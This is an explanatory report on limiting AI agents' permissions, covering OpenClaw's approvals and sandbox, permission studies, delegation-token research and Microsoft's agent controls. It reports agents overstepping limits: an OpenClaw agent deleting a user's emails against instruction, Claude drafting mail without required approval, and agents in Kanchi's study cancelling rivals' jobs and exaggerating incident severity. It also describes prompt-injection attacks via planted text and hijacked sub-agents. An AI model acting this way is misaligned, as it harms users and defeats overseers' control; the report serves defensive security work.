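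Once an owner turns on the approval system, OpenClaw refuses any command whose approval prompt gets no answer, unless the owner has chosen otherwise. It ties each approval to the exact command and, where possible, to the contents of the script involved, to stop an agent from getting approval for a harmless script and then rewriting it. "Always allow" normally covers the same command in the same folder, but for some outside tools in sessions that run through Codex, it covers every use of the tool. A standing approval for a tool that deletes messages would then let the agent delete any message in the account.

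When the owner turns on the sandbox, tools get a separate working folder by default and cannot open the agent's usual one. OpenClaw also does not attach folders that commonly hold passwords and keys. The sandbox is not a perfect security boundary, according to OpenClaw. Version 2.0, released in August, added another sandbox for untrusted code, also off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register.

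A household might run a sandboxed agent for a family chat and an unrestricted one for its owner. By default, the unrestricted agent can read the sandboxed agent's conversations, including any planted text, so the sandbox does not fully separate the two. The owner can restrict this access and can also make OpenClaw refuse to start sub-agents outside a sandbox.

Add-ons called plugins run inside the Gateway, so the tool sandbox does not confine them. OpenClaw has no built-in check that blocks dangerous code during installation. An owner can supply a program that allows, warns about or blocks each add-on, but few people would write one for a home computer.

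OpenClaw stores conversation logs on the owner's machine. It also keeps a list of standing approvals for scheduled jobs, where the owner can see how often each job has used its approval and revoke it. In April, the Cloud Security Alliance warned that other users of the same computer might be able to read the logs, and that OpenClaw kept account credentials in unencrypted files. The secret store in version 2.0 is also unencrypted, according to ClawBeat. An agent with full command access can probably read these files and alter the logs, so the logs are weak evidence after an attack.

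### A deleted inbox and a security test

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox but failed when she connected her real one. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

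LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during compaction, when the agent condenses a long conversation. Compaction can also make Claude Code lose a user's stated limits. The larger inbox may have filled the conversation until OpenClaw condensed it and dropped Yue's instruction. This explanation is plausible, but no outside investigation has confirmed it. Fortune (2026) and the other outlets rely on Yue's posts, and they disagree on whether the agent deleted all the messages or archived some.

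Her instruction was a sentence in the prompt, and no software enforced it. If the agent was deleting mail through shell commands, today's `ask` mode would have held back any command not on the approved list, even after compaction. A mail program on that list could still have deleted messages unless the owner had limited the entry to safe uses such as listing mail. She could also learn little from the agent's weeks of good behaviour on the test inbox, which may have been too small to trigger compaction.

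Choosing a different model can also weaken an agent's defences. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports attacks on OpenClaw with two models, grouped by the stage of the agent's work they target. With GPT-5.4 mini, OpenClaw stopped all attacks on its add-on system but did relatively poorly when taking in outside text and when updating its stored state. With Kimi-K2.5, attacks succeeded in more categories, and planning became a clear weak point. At that stage, an attacker might persuade the agent to run unauthorised commands.

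The evaluation interprets the 100% as a sign of fairly complete protection against malicious add-ons, but this is doubtful because OpenClaw's October documentation describes plugins as trusted code and lists no built-in blocking. The model itself may have refused the particular attacks in the test. If so, an owner who switches to a cheaper model could lose protection without changing any security settings.

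### Ways of asking for permission

An agent can ask for permission once at installation, at the start of each task, or before every action, or it can follow rules the user has written. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They gave the agents access to a test Gmail account or a folder, repeated the same tasks under each setting, and then tried to withdraw access.

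Asking the user for permission once takes the least effort, and this is roughly what happens when an OpenClaw owner connects an account and keeps the defaults. But the user has to foresee every later use, and may find the decision hard to reverse. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder. A new session started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened.

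Asking before every action gives the user the most control but requires the most attention. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode worked this way, and Michael and Roesner could not switch the prompts off. The Claude chatbot offered a similar setting, "Needs approval", but did not always follow it. It created an email draft without asking, and its log listed the action as needing no approval. A draft does little harm by itself, but the user had chosen to be asked first. The researchers reproduced the failure at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

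Granting permissions for each task lets an agent's access change with the job. Five of the proposals use the user's request and its context to predict what access the agent will need, so the user has nothing to fill in, though the prediction may be wrong. In Sharma and Grossman's *AC4A* (2026), a user can write that the agent may see the calendar for July, and a model turns the sentence into a formal permission that the user can check and correct. When the software refuses a request, it shows which permission is missing. The connected applications supply the code that enforces the limits, and that code could itself rely on a language model, so Michael and Roesner do not count the enforcement as fully predictable.

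Written rules take more work at the start but should save work later. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group was asked to approve each action. A second was asked only about the actions that a reviewing model referred to them. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for reading private information, spending, sending and deleting.

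| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The group with rules did worst because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the action came up, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The 16 "never" rules stopped all 31 unrequested actions they covered. In the second group, the model had referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so a person had approved every one that went ahead.

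After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved everything remained statistically significant. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, which weakens the random assignment. Some of the unrequested actions gave little cause for concern. All 31 people with an "ask" rule who saw a request to call the airport and confirm a flight approved it, and many real travellers might welcome the call. It is more worrying that 17 of 29 people in the rules group approved the permanent deletion of the timesheet.

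A "never" rule also works only if the software correctly identifies the tools it covers. Participants in the study used fixed categories that Yan had checked. In a separate test, a language model sorted tools by their descriptions, and a "never" rule based on its labels missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan concludes that the sorter is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

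None of the 21 proposals in Michael and Roesner's review had precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement while requiring little work from the user. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later.

### Limits set by the browser or operating system

A browser or operating system can enforce limits from outside the agent, so the owner doesn't have to build them. Google published such a design for agents in Chrome in December 2025. A second model checks each planned action against the user's goal. It receives information about the action but not the text of the web page, much as Claude Code's classifier works without tool results. Chrome also restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task, some of which it may only read, without clicking or typing. It asks the user before the agent visits a sensitive site such as a bank, signs in with a saved password or completes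 a purchase.

These limits suit people who would never write a list of approved commands. But they apply to Chrome's own agent and would not stop OpenClaw from running a shell command on the same computer. Google's design also relies on models for some decisions, including which sites are relevant, so a cleverly written page might still get around the limits.

Microsoft began testing a separate workspace for agents in Windows in November 2025. The agent gets its own account and desktop session, so Windows can apply its file permissions separately from the user's. In that preview, the feature was off until an administrator turned it on, and it covered a fixed set of personal folders, including Documents, Desktop and Downloads. On a home computer the administrator is usually the owner, but the owner decides on folder access once and Windows enforces that decision. An agent confined this way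 could still damage the files in those folders.

Running the browser on another computer protects local files but not online accounts. When Michael and Roesner tried ChatGPT's agent mode, it worked in a remote browser and they found no permissions to set. It accessed Gmail without asking for approval, which ChatGPT's chat mode required for the same kind of action.

### Tidying an inbox under two kinds of access

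Suppose an owner asks an agent to archive old newsletters and suggest other messages to delete. With account-wide access, the agent can read, send and delete anything in the mailbox. It opens thousands of messages to find the newsletters, and any of them may contain instructions planted by an attacker. The attacker could tell the agent to forward a tax return, or to look for a password-reset link for another of the owner's accounts. Even without an attacker, the agent might lose the instruction to wait for approval, as Yue's may have done, and start deleting messages.

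To limit the agent's access to its task, the owner might write that until midnight it can see and archive newsletters from before 2026. Software turns this into a permission with no right to send or delete, and the owner checks it before the agent starts. If a newsletter contains planted instructions to forward a tax return, the agent can neither open the tax return nor send mail. If the agent loses the instruction to only suggest deletions, the software still refuses each attempt to delete. To suggest deletions among other messages, the agent would need a second permission, perhaps to read only their senders and subject lines.

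The agent could still archive something the owner wanted to keep in view, but the owner can move it back. The permission also depends on how the software identifies newsletters, and it may mistake a shop's bill for one. Older permissions can also give the agent more access than the new one allows. In AC4A, removing a permission does not end access if another still covers the same data, and the user has to keep track of the overlaps.

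The limit also has to apply to every route into the mailbox. If an agent has full command access and can open a file containing the mail password, it can log in directly and bypass the permission. An OpenClaw owner who wants to limit the agent's mail access to a particular task therefore also has to turn on the sandbox or restrict commands, and keep the password where the agent's tools cannot reach it.

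## Experiments on authority passed between agents

When an agent hands part of its job to another agent, it usually hands over some access too, and a limit on the first agent may not apply to the second. In 2026 several researchers proposed and tested ways to limit the access passed along with a task. Most of their papers are preprints with simulated tests, so they are better evidence of how the mechanisms work than of how well a company's agents would behave.

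### A test that assumes the model has failed

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) proposes a test in which an attacker controls everything an agent's model outputs. To pass, a system must keep the agent within the authority explicitly delegated to it, prevent credentials stolen from the agent from working elsewhere, and record who delegated the agent's actions. Training a model to resist prompt injection doesn't help a system pass, because the test assumes the injection has worked.

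Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measures compromises and harmful executions separately. A compromise happens when a model requests something outside its task's authority, and a harmful execution happens when software carries that request out. Better permission rules can reduce harmful executions while the number of compromises stays the same. To compare two sets of rules, Hagverdiyev submits the same request to both. If the model produced a new request for each set, the results might differ only because the requests did.

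Dantuluri and Sundi consider four threats. An agent may become a confused deputy. An attacker may copy an agent's token, the piece of data that proves its right to use a service, and use it from another machine. Planted text may lead an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't need. An attacker may also take over a sub-agent that has more access than its part of the job requires. Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements from these threats. The table compares these requirements with the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools.

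| Requirement | Threats it addresses | Met by MCP's specification |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent's authority traces back to a person | Confused deputy, hijacked sub-agent | Partly |
| Each handover can narrow authority but never widen it | Confused deputy, excess permissions, hijacked sub-agent | No |
| A token works only for the agent that received it | Token theft | Partly |
| Tokens expire quickly | Token theft, excess permissions | Yes |
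| Keys and secrets change automatically | Token theft | Partly |
| Revoking authority takes effect promptly at every checkpoint | Confused deputy, hijacked sub-agent | Partly |
| A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its chain of delegation | All four, after the event | No |
| Software outside the model decides what to allow | All four | Partly |

The researchers first attacked a default runtime they had built to model common practice. It gave one broad token to the main agent, passed the same token to every sub-agent and tool, and let the model decide which actions were acceptable. All four attacks were bound to succeed, and did, because the runtime met none of the eight requirements. The result therefore matters only if real frameworks work the same way.

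Three of the four they examined do so by default. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which developers use to build multi-agent systems, met none of the requirements. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. None of the frameworks claims to be an authorisation system, and developers can add one, so the finding applies only to the frameworks as supplied. The ratings for MCP are less certain than they appear in the table, because a separate comparison of standards in the same paper rates MCP as lacking key changes and revocation but partly providing the log, the reverse of the ratings here.

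Many developers seem to add no authentication to their MCP servers. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without it.

### Credentials for one task

Many services accept a token from anyone who presents it, so an agent that receives its owner's ordinary token can do whatever the owner can do until the token expires. A safer system issues a token when the task starts, ties it to one agent, limits it to the actions and records the task needs, and lets it expire when the task ends. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends this kind of access in high-stakes fields such as healthcare, with human approval where appropriate.

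If the agent then delegates, a sub-agent should receive only permissions that its parent holds and that its own task needs, and they should expire no later than the parent's:

- sub-agent's permissions ⊆ parent's permissions ∩ needs of the sub-agent's task
- sub-agent's expiry time ≤ parent's expiry time

Authority can then shrink but not grow as it passes down a chain. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for such delegation, applies this limit to the whole chain by letting an action use only the privileges that every agent in the chain holds. Ordinary logins handle this badly because older services require a token to name a single identity. A request that has passed through three agents must therefore be presented as coming from just one of them, or it fails.

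Cryptography can enforce the narrowing of authority. A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, such as "only invoice 1047" or "only until noon", without contacting the issuer. The signature on each new restriction depends on the signature before it, so a holder who deletes a restriction cannot produce a valid signature for what remains. The design in *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong and colleagues, 2026) also records what a permission is for and how many more times an agent may pass it on. Revoking one permission cancels every permission derived from it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes grants that take effect only after several people approve them.

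Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that issues a new, narrower token at each handover and checks every tool call. It stopped all four attacks and 11 more aimed at the broker itself. In 2,000 random scenarios, a hijacked sub-agent with the shared token could reach all 8,100 actions in a simulated environment, while one with a narrowed token could reach 1.5 on average. The 1.5 is the average size of the tasks the researchers delegated, so the result confirms that the broker enforces the limits it receives, but someone still has to choose those limits correctly.

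The broker checks an agent's authority and not its intentions, so it stops a confused deputy only when the attacker wants something outside the narrowed permission. It also relies on proof of each agent's identity. When the researchers let an attacker impersonate the agent, a stolen token worked. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles. They have not released the broker's code, and they tested it without a live model.

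### An invoice split among four agents

Suppose a clerk asks an orchestrator to prepare a £4,200 payment for invoice 1047 from a regular supplier. The payment system has separate rights to read invoices, draft payments and approve payments. The clerk holds the rights to read and draft, and a finance manager holds the right to approve.

| Agent | Authority comes from | Permission | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
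| Orchestrator | Clerk | Read this supplier's invoices and draft payments to it of up to £5,000 | 12:00 |
| Reader | Orchestrator | Read invoice 1047 | 10:15 |
| Drafter | Orchestrator | Draft one payment of up to £4,200 to the supplier's account on file | 10:30 |
| Approver | Finance manager | Approve that draft if nobody has changed it | 11:00 |

If the orchestrator tried to give the reader the right to approve payments, the software could refuse automatically, because the orchestrator doesn't have that right. But the orchestrator does have the right to draft payments, so comparing the two sets of permissions wouldn't be enough to stop it from passing that right on. The software would have to determine that reading an invoice doesn't require drafting a payment.

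The manager authorises the approver directly for a similar reason. Under the subset rule, the orchestrator could delegate the right to approve only if it held that right itself. If it did, an attacker who hijacked the orchestrator could both draft and approve a payment.

Suppose the invoice contains hidden text saying that the supplier has changed banks. The reader agent treats this as true. It can't draft or approve a payment, but it can report the false account number to the orchestrator, which passes it to the drafter. The payment system refuses the draft because the drafter's permission covers only the account on file. If the permission covered any account, the drafter would become a confused deputy.

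A thief who copied the reader's token at 10:10 could not use it from another machine, and the token would expire at 10:15. If the clerk cancelled the job at 10:05, the orchestrator, the reader and the drafter would all lose their permissions. The approver's permission came from a different person, so it would last until the manager cancelled it or it expired.

*MasDrift* (2026) describes a failure in which agents pass on the user's goal at every handover but weaken or drop the user's restrictions. For example, the clerk might say not to draft anything until the goods have arrived, and the orchestrator might leave out that condition when it tells the drafter to prepare the payment. The condition still applies if the system has recorded it in the drafter's permission.

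Someone must first translate the clerk's request into these permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that several early proposals narrow authority at each handover, but that nobody has settled how to describe a task in terms precise enough for software and still understandable to users.

### Predicting permissions from the task

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested how well a model can predict which permissions a task needs from the task's description. The dataset contained 600 synthetic requests to a fictional company with six departments. Each request had a label listing the minimum permissions it needed from a set of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the requests and tested it on the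 other 100.

The model reads the description and gives each permission a probability before work starts, so text that the agent reads later cannot affect the prediction. Riskier permissions need a higher probability. In the recommended configuration, the minimum is 80% for database access and 40% for the least risky permissions. The system then removes any permissions the user's department may never have, along with certain dangerous combinations.

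Noyan compared RoBERTa-large with a simple word-frequency method and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model that received six examples. RoBERTa-large used slightly looser thresholds here than the recommended ones. In the last row, each unnecessary permission has a weight from one to three, depending on its risk.

| | Word frequencies | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that received an unnecessary permission | 33% | 42% | 23% |
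| Tasks that lacked a necessary permission | 43% | 11% | 21% |
| Average weight of unnecessary permissions per task | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.63 |

RoBERTa-large granted less unnecessary access than Haiku but left nearly twice as many tasks without a permission they needed. The recommended thresholds cut the average weight to 0.53, but 21% of tasks still lacked a needed permission. Because the test used only 100 requests, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%. A refusal becomes more likely when an orchestrator divides a job among sub-agents. If each of three sub-agents had an independent 21% chance of lacking a needed permission, about half of all jobs would have at least one refusal.

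Before the tests, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and average precision, the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, had to be at least 0.90. No configuration met both conditions. Restricting external email to a fixed list of approved recipients helped, but 18% of tasks still lacked a permission.

The full system removed 84.4% of the risk-weighted access that an agent would have with all 15 permissions, while department limits alone removed 27.9%. The score also rises when a system removes permissions that a task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Still, the large gap supports Noyan's argument that access based on a person's job is much too broad for an agent with a single task.

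The ban on dangerous combinations removed nothing further while the model was working. Without the model, it reduced three departments' limits by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Almost all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions in a banned combination. Noyan suggests monitoring whether both permissions are actually used, which would avoid most of these refusals, but has not tested this.

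All 600 requests were legitimate, so the errors don't show how the model would handle an attack. Noyan expects the model to grant too much access if an attacker can alter the task description. An orchestrator writes the task descriptions for its sub-agents, so a hijacked orchestrator could request excessive access for them. The subset rule would then limit the sub-agents to the access the orchestrator already had.

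### Tracking information between agents

A different approach limits an agent according to where its information came from. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SEAgent. It uses mandatory access control, in which every program must follow central rules that it cannot change. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, how sensitive that action is, and whether its results are private or trustworthy. Each agent has a label showing whether it comes from a verified source.

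While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of which agents and tools have passed information to which others, and checks it for forbidden paths before each tool call. In one example, a user installs a web-search agent from an unverified source, and its hidden instructions make it ask a smart-lock agent to unlock the front door. The smart-lock agent is permitted to unlock doors, so a check on its permissions alone would allow the call. SEAgent blocks the call because the graph contains a path from an unverified agent to a sensitive tool.

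The subset rule would also stop this attack if the lock's software could trace the request to the search agent, which has no right to unlock doors. SEAgent can stop an attack without knowing which permissions a task needs, but it allows any call that matches no rule. It therefore protects only against patterns its administrators have anticipated, whereas a task-specific token permits only the actions it lists.

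On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. The researchers wrote the rules with such attacks in mind and checked the tools' labels by hand, so a company with poorer labels should expect some attacks to succeed. They had no large set of tests for attacks between agents and relied on case studies such as the front door. They also turned rule enforcement off when they measured how well groups of agents completed their tasks, so the study does not show how often SEAgent would obstruct legitimate work between agents.

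With a single agent, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks, both of which involved consulting Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so the label would also let planted instructions through. In the invoice task, if the invoice came from outside the company, SEAgent would probably also block the draft payment, because its rule against prompt injection forbids sensitive changes that follow from unverified outside text. The company could set SEAgent to request human approval instead, but employees would then have to keep approving routine payments.

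### Permitted but not assigned

Companies often give agents broad access and rely on written instructions to keep each one to its own work. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tested whether agents follow such instructions when no software enforces them. There was no attacker, and nobody told the agents to interfere with each other.

Two agents using the same model each had to prepare a software release before a deadline, and they shared the machines that did the processing. Each agent's instructions assigned it one pipeline, the sequence of jobs that produces a release, but its account could also cancel or restart the other's. Kanchi varied three conditions:

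- **Reward:** an agent's reward depended either on its own score or on the difference between the two scores.
- **Listing:** the possible actions shown to the agent either included interfering with the other pipeline or left it out. The tool for doing so was available either way.
- **Payoff:** the prompt either stated the consequence of interfering or did not.

With competitive rewards, an agent received 50 plus half the difference between its score and its rival's. An agent that scored 0 against a rival's 100 would receive 0. If it cancelled one of the rival's jobs, the rival's score would fall to 0 and the agent's reward would rise to 50, although the agent's release was no closer to completion.

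The three choices combine to give eight conditions, and Kanchi aimed to run 52 episodes per condition with each of three models. The table shows how many episodes included interference.

| Reward | Interference listed | Payoff stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either (four conditions) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
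| Independent | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No agent interfered unless the action was on its list, even when interfering would have benefited it. The agents may have assumed that listed actions were acceptable, but the experiment cannot establish their reasons. In the competitive condition, all three models interfered more when the payoff was stated. Without a stated payoff, competition had a statistically clear effect only on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

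Developers can therefore reduce the risk by leaving other agents' resources off the list, but this is weak protection. There was no interference in 52 episodes, but the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. Kanchi also excluded prompt injection, and planted text describing the action and its benefit might have the same effect as listing the action.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 episodes, although the action was not listed as an option in 20 of them. Their stated reasons mostly concerned harm or fairness to the other agent and seldom mentioned whose work it was, so they might still exceed an assignment when they see no victim. Opus 5.5 also showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

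Kanchi tested enforcement in a second simulation, where each of two agents had to resolve a security incident and both needed the same escalation slot. There was enough time for both to finish. One defence was a fixed rule that blocked any action on the other agent's incident. The other was a smaller language model that received each call and the list of assignments. Each model ran 40 episodes under each arrangement.

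| | No defence | Fixed rule | Reviewing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with interference: GLM-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Episodes with interference: Sonnet 4.5 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Episodes with interference: DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Other agent missed its deadline: GLM-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other agent missed its deadline: Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Other agent missed its deadline: DeepSeek V3.2 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

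The fixed rule was certain to stop what Kanchi counted as interference, because it refused exactly those actions. The fall in missed deadlines is more informative, since agents could still have delayed their rivals in other ways. A few did so by exaggerating the severity of their own incident to take the slot, and one such report made the other agent miss its deadline. Neither defence could stop this, because an agent is allowed to set the severity of its own incident. Checking these reports would require independent evidence of how serious the incident was.

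The fixed rule refuses everything outside the current assignment, so it has nearly the same effect as adjusting permissions for every task, which Kanchi argues organisations cannot realistically do. Keeping the list of assignments up to date is harder, but the experiment used a simple list that never changed.

This preprint has one author, and its experiments used two agents at a time in simulated workplaces. In the release experiment, the agent that started behind never finished its own release, so the results mostly describe agents that were losing. GLM-5 returned no text for about a third of its calls in two of the unlisted conditions, which could partly explain its zeros there. Kanchi also lost some records when 50 Sonnet 4.5 episodes crashed, though that probably made the undefended agents look slightly better than they were.

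### Harmless permissions that combine

Agents that each stay within their own permissions may together be able to do something nobody meant to allow. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such combinations before the agents start work. The method treats one agent as able to influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. It then counts everything the second agent can do as part of the first agent's possible reach.

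In one of Parisel's examples, a finance agent can write to a record of wire transfers and to a queue of signing approvals. An engineering agent reads the queue and can open a release manifest, the list of what goes into a software release, once an approval permits it, but it cannot approve its own access. The finance agent cannot open the manifest, but an attacker who hijacked that agent could approve the engineering agent's access and perhaps send the engineering agent instructions through the same queue.

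In another example, a requesting agent writes the evidence that a deciding agent uses to approve the requester's access. The requester has no right to approve anything, but it can mislead the deciding agent. The invoice task would have the same weakness if the approver relied on the drafter's summary. A hijacked drafter could then obtain approval for a bad payment even if every permission satisfied the subset rule. The approver should instead compare the draft with the purchase order and the supplier's account on file, provided that neither the drafter nor the supplier can edit them.

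Parisel decides which links deserve attention by measuring how far apart two resources are in the company's structure. The distance is 2^−(2*D*+1), where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, multiplied by a sensitivity factor from 1 to 2. In the paper's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, at depth 1, which gives 1/8. A sensitivity factor of 1.75 raises the distance to about 0.22, which is also the example's threshold for counting a link.

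That threshold would miss the invoice problem, because two resources inside Finance share a unit at depth 2 or lower, so their distance is at most 1/32 × 2, or about 0.06. A company could lower the threshold to catch a drafter influencing an approver, but it would then have many more links to review, and Parisel doesn't measure how many of those would be real dangers. The distance is also the same whether an agent reads a record or deletes it.

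Checks on individual actions miss such combinations too. Pandey and Jain (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, asked nine language models to judge constructed cases in which actions that looked acceptable individually broke a wider policy when combined. When the models judged the actions separately, they blocked these actions about as rarely as harmless ones. When they saw the two activity records together, they recognised the violation. They had failed mainly because they lacked information, so a more capable model given one action at a time might do no better.

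A check that records earlier actions can supply some of that information. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes one that compares each request with earlier actions in the session and refuses it if it would complete a forbidden combination. In tests on 949 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, the agents' success at their legitimate tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. For the invoice, the check would need a single history covering both the drafter and the approver, because with separate histories it could not detect that one had written the evidence the other relied on.

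## Controls for all the agents in an organisation: Microsoft's system

The four agents that handled invoice 1047 had permissions written down in advance. But a large company may run thousands of agents, including some its security team doesn't know about. Microsoft sells a system meant to find these agents, limit what each can do and stop those that go wrong. Some parts were already available on 19 October, when Abdo (2026), Microsoft's corporate vice-president for identity and network access, announced several more in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*.

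The table gives each part's status on 17 November, when Microsoft announced further releases at its annual Ignite conference.

| Part | Purpose | Status on 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 365 | Lists the company's agents, their owners and their tools | On general sale since May; agents on laptops added in preview in June |
| Entra Agent ID | Gives each agent its own identity | First previewed in May 2025; rollout to agents on other companies' platforms due to finish in December |
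| Microsoft Execution Containers | Run agents in a sandbox | General release announced in early October |
| Dynamic Permissions | Limit an agent's access to its current task | Announced on 19 October; preview page open to administrators |
| Dynamic Agent Risk | Estimates how dangerous an agent's current activity is | Announced on 19 October; in preview |
| Dynamic Conditional Access | Restricts an agent when its risk rises | Announced on 19 October |
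| Guardian Agents | Investigate and contain other agents | Announced on 19 October as part of Project Perception, which went on general release on 17 November |

### Agents the security team doesn't know about

Employees install agents on laptops, developers build them in cloud services, and suppliers add them to software the company already uses. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a sales team that builds agents in Salesforce, a data team that uses Databricks and developers who use Amazon's cloud. Each platform may keep its own records, in which case the security team has to look in all three. Microsoft also notes that agents often work with their users' permissions, which makes it hard to tell an agent's actions from an employee's.

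Microsoft's deputy security chief, Terrell Cox, says the company has hundreds of thousands of agents in its own environment, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions*. Customers have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May, though that figure doesn't show how many of them do regular work.

An October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers suggests that many companies overestimate how much of their AI agents' activity they can see. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. Three quarters had encountered an AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported an agent that connected to a system without security approval,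 and similar shares reported agents that reached forbidden data or started an unapproved action.

The survey also asked respondents to name their two main controls for AI. Only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, the least popular option. Instructions and constraints built into the AI ranked near the top, along with outside containment and human oversight. Yet most respondents agreed that limiting access matters more than trying to predict every threat. These answers may conflict less than they seem to, because respondents could choose only two controls and outside containment also limits what an agent can reach.

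Help Net Security does not name the survey's sponsor. It quotes only one expert, Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between computers. Illumio is therefore probably the sponsor, and it would benefit from a finding that companies neglect access limits. The answers are also self-reported, so some of the 49% may be wrong about what they can audit.

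### Finding and listing agents

Agent 365 keeps a registry that records what each agent is, where it was created, who owns it and which tools it uses. An administrator connects a platform such as Salesforce once, and Agent 365 copies that platform's agents into the registry. For some platforms, it also shows what users asked an agent to do, what the agent did, and which models, tools or other agents it called.

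Agents on laptops are harder to find because employees can install them without telling anyone. CRN's *Microsoft’s Vasu Jakkal On Why AI Agents Need Human-Level Security Controls* (2026) describes a preview that added them to the registry. In October, Microsoft announced an increase in the number of recognised types from 25 to 60, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. The system finds agents through observed activity, not installation alone, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026). An agent installed but never run may therefore be missing from the registry.

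A home-made agent may be missing too. An employee with some programming skill can write a basic one in a short script, and it may match none of the 60 types. Microsoft says its security sensors can also find previously unknown agents, but has not said what share they miss.

The security team can use a registry to find out whom to contact when an agent misbehaves, though a registry stops nothing by itself. According to IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, no agent at Avanade, a consultancy that works with Microsoft, should go live without a named person to call if it breaks. Avanade's chief AI officer says the question of whom to call often has no real answer.

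Microsoft argues that governing agents without a clear inventory is guesswork. Nandakumara disagrees, and advises companies to start with an agent that can reach data they can't risk losing, write down the three or four things it needs to do, and restrict it to those. Each argument favours the products of the company making it. Nandakumara's approach restricts a known agent sooner, but it doesn't find the others. A limit on the customer database itself would also cover unknown agents, if the database can distinguish an agent from the employee whose account it uses.

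### A separate identity for each agent

Entra is Microsoft's service for managing accounts and sign-ins. One version of its agent identities is for agents built on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It represents each agent as a service principal, which is an account for a program instead of a person. The account has its own permissions, and the organisation can close it when the agent is retired. The agent also doesn't need a password in its prompt or code. Planted text might get the agent to reveal a password kept there.

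If an agent has its own identity, the company can block it without locking out the employee who uses it. The company can also apply Conditional Access, Microsoft's rules for allowing or refusing access according to current risk and the state of the device. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation* (2026) describes access packages that contain only some of the user's permissions, and audits of the access each agent has received.

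In November, Microsoft began giving these identities automatically to agents on connected platforms, including platforms from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The controls vary by platform. In its October announcement, Microsoft also promised identities for agents found on laptops, including some that nobody had connected to its systems.

An identity shows which agent made a request, but not whether the agent is following its user's instructions or an attacker's. On a laptop, an agent might also use the employee's open browser session, and the online service could then record the agent's actions as the employee's.

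### Permissions that end with the task

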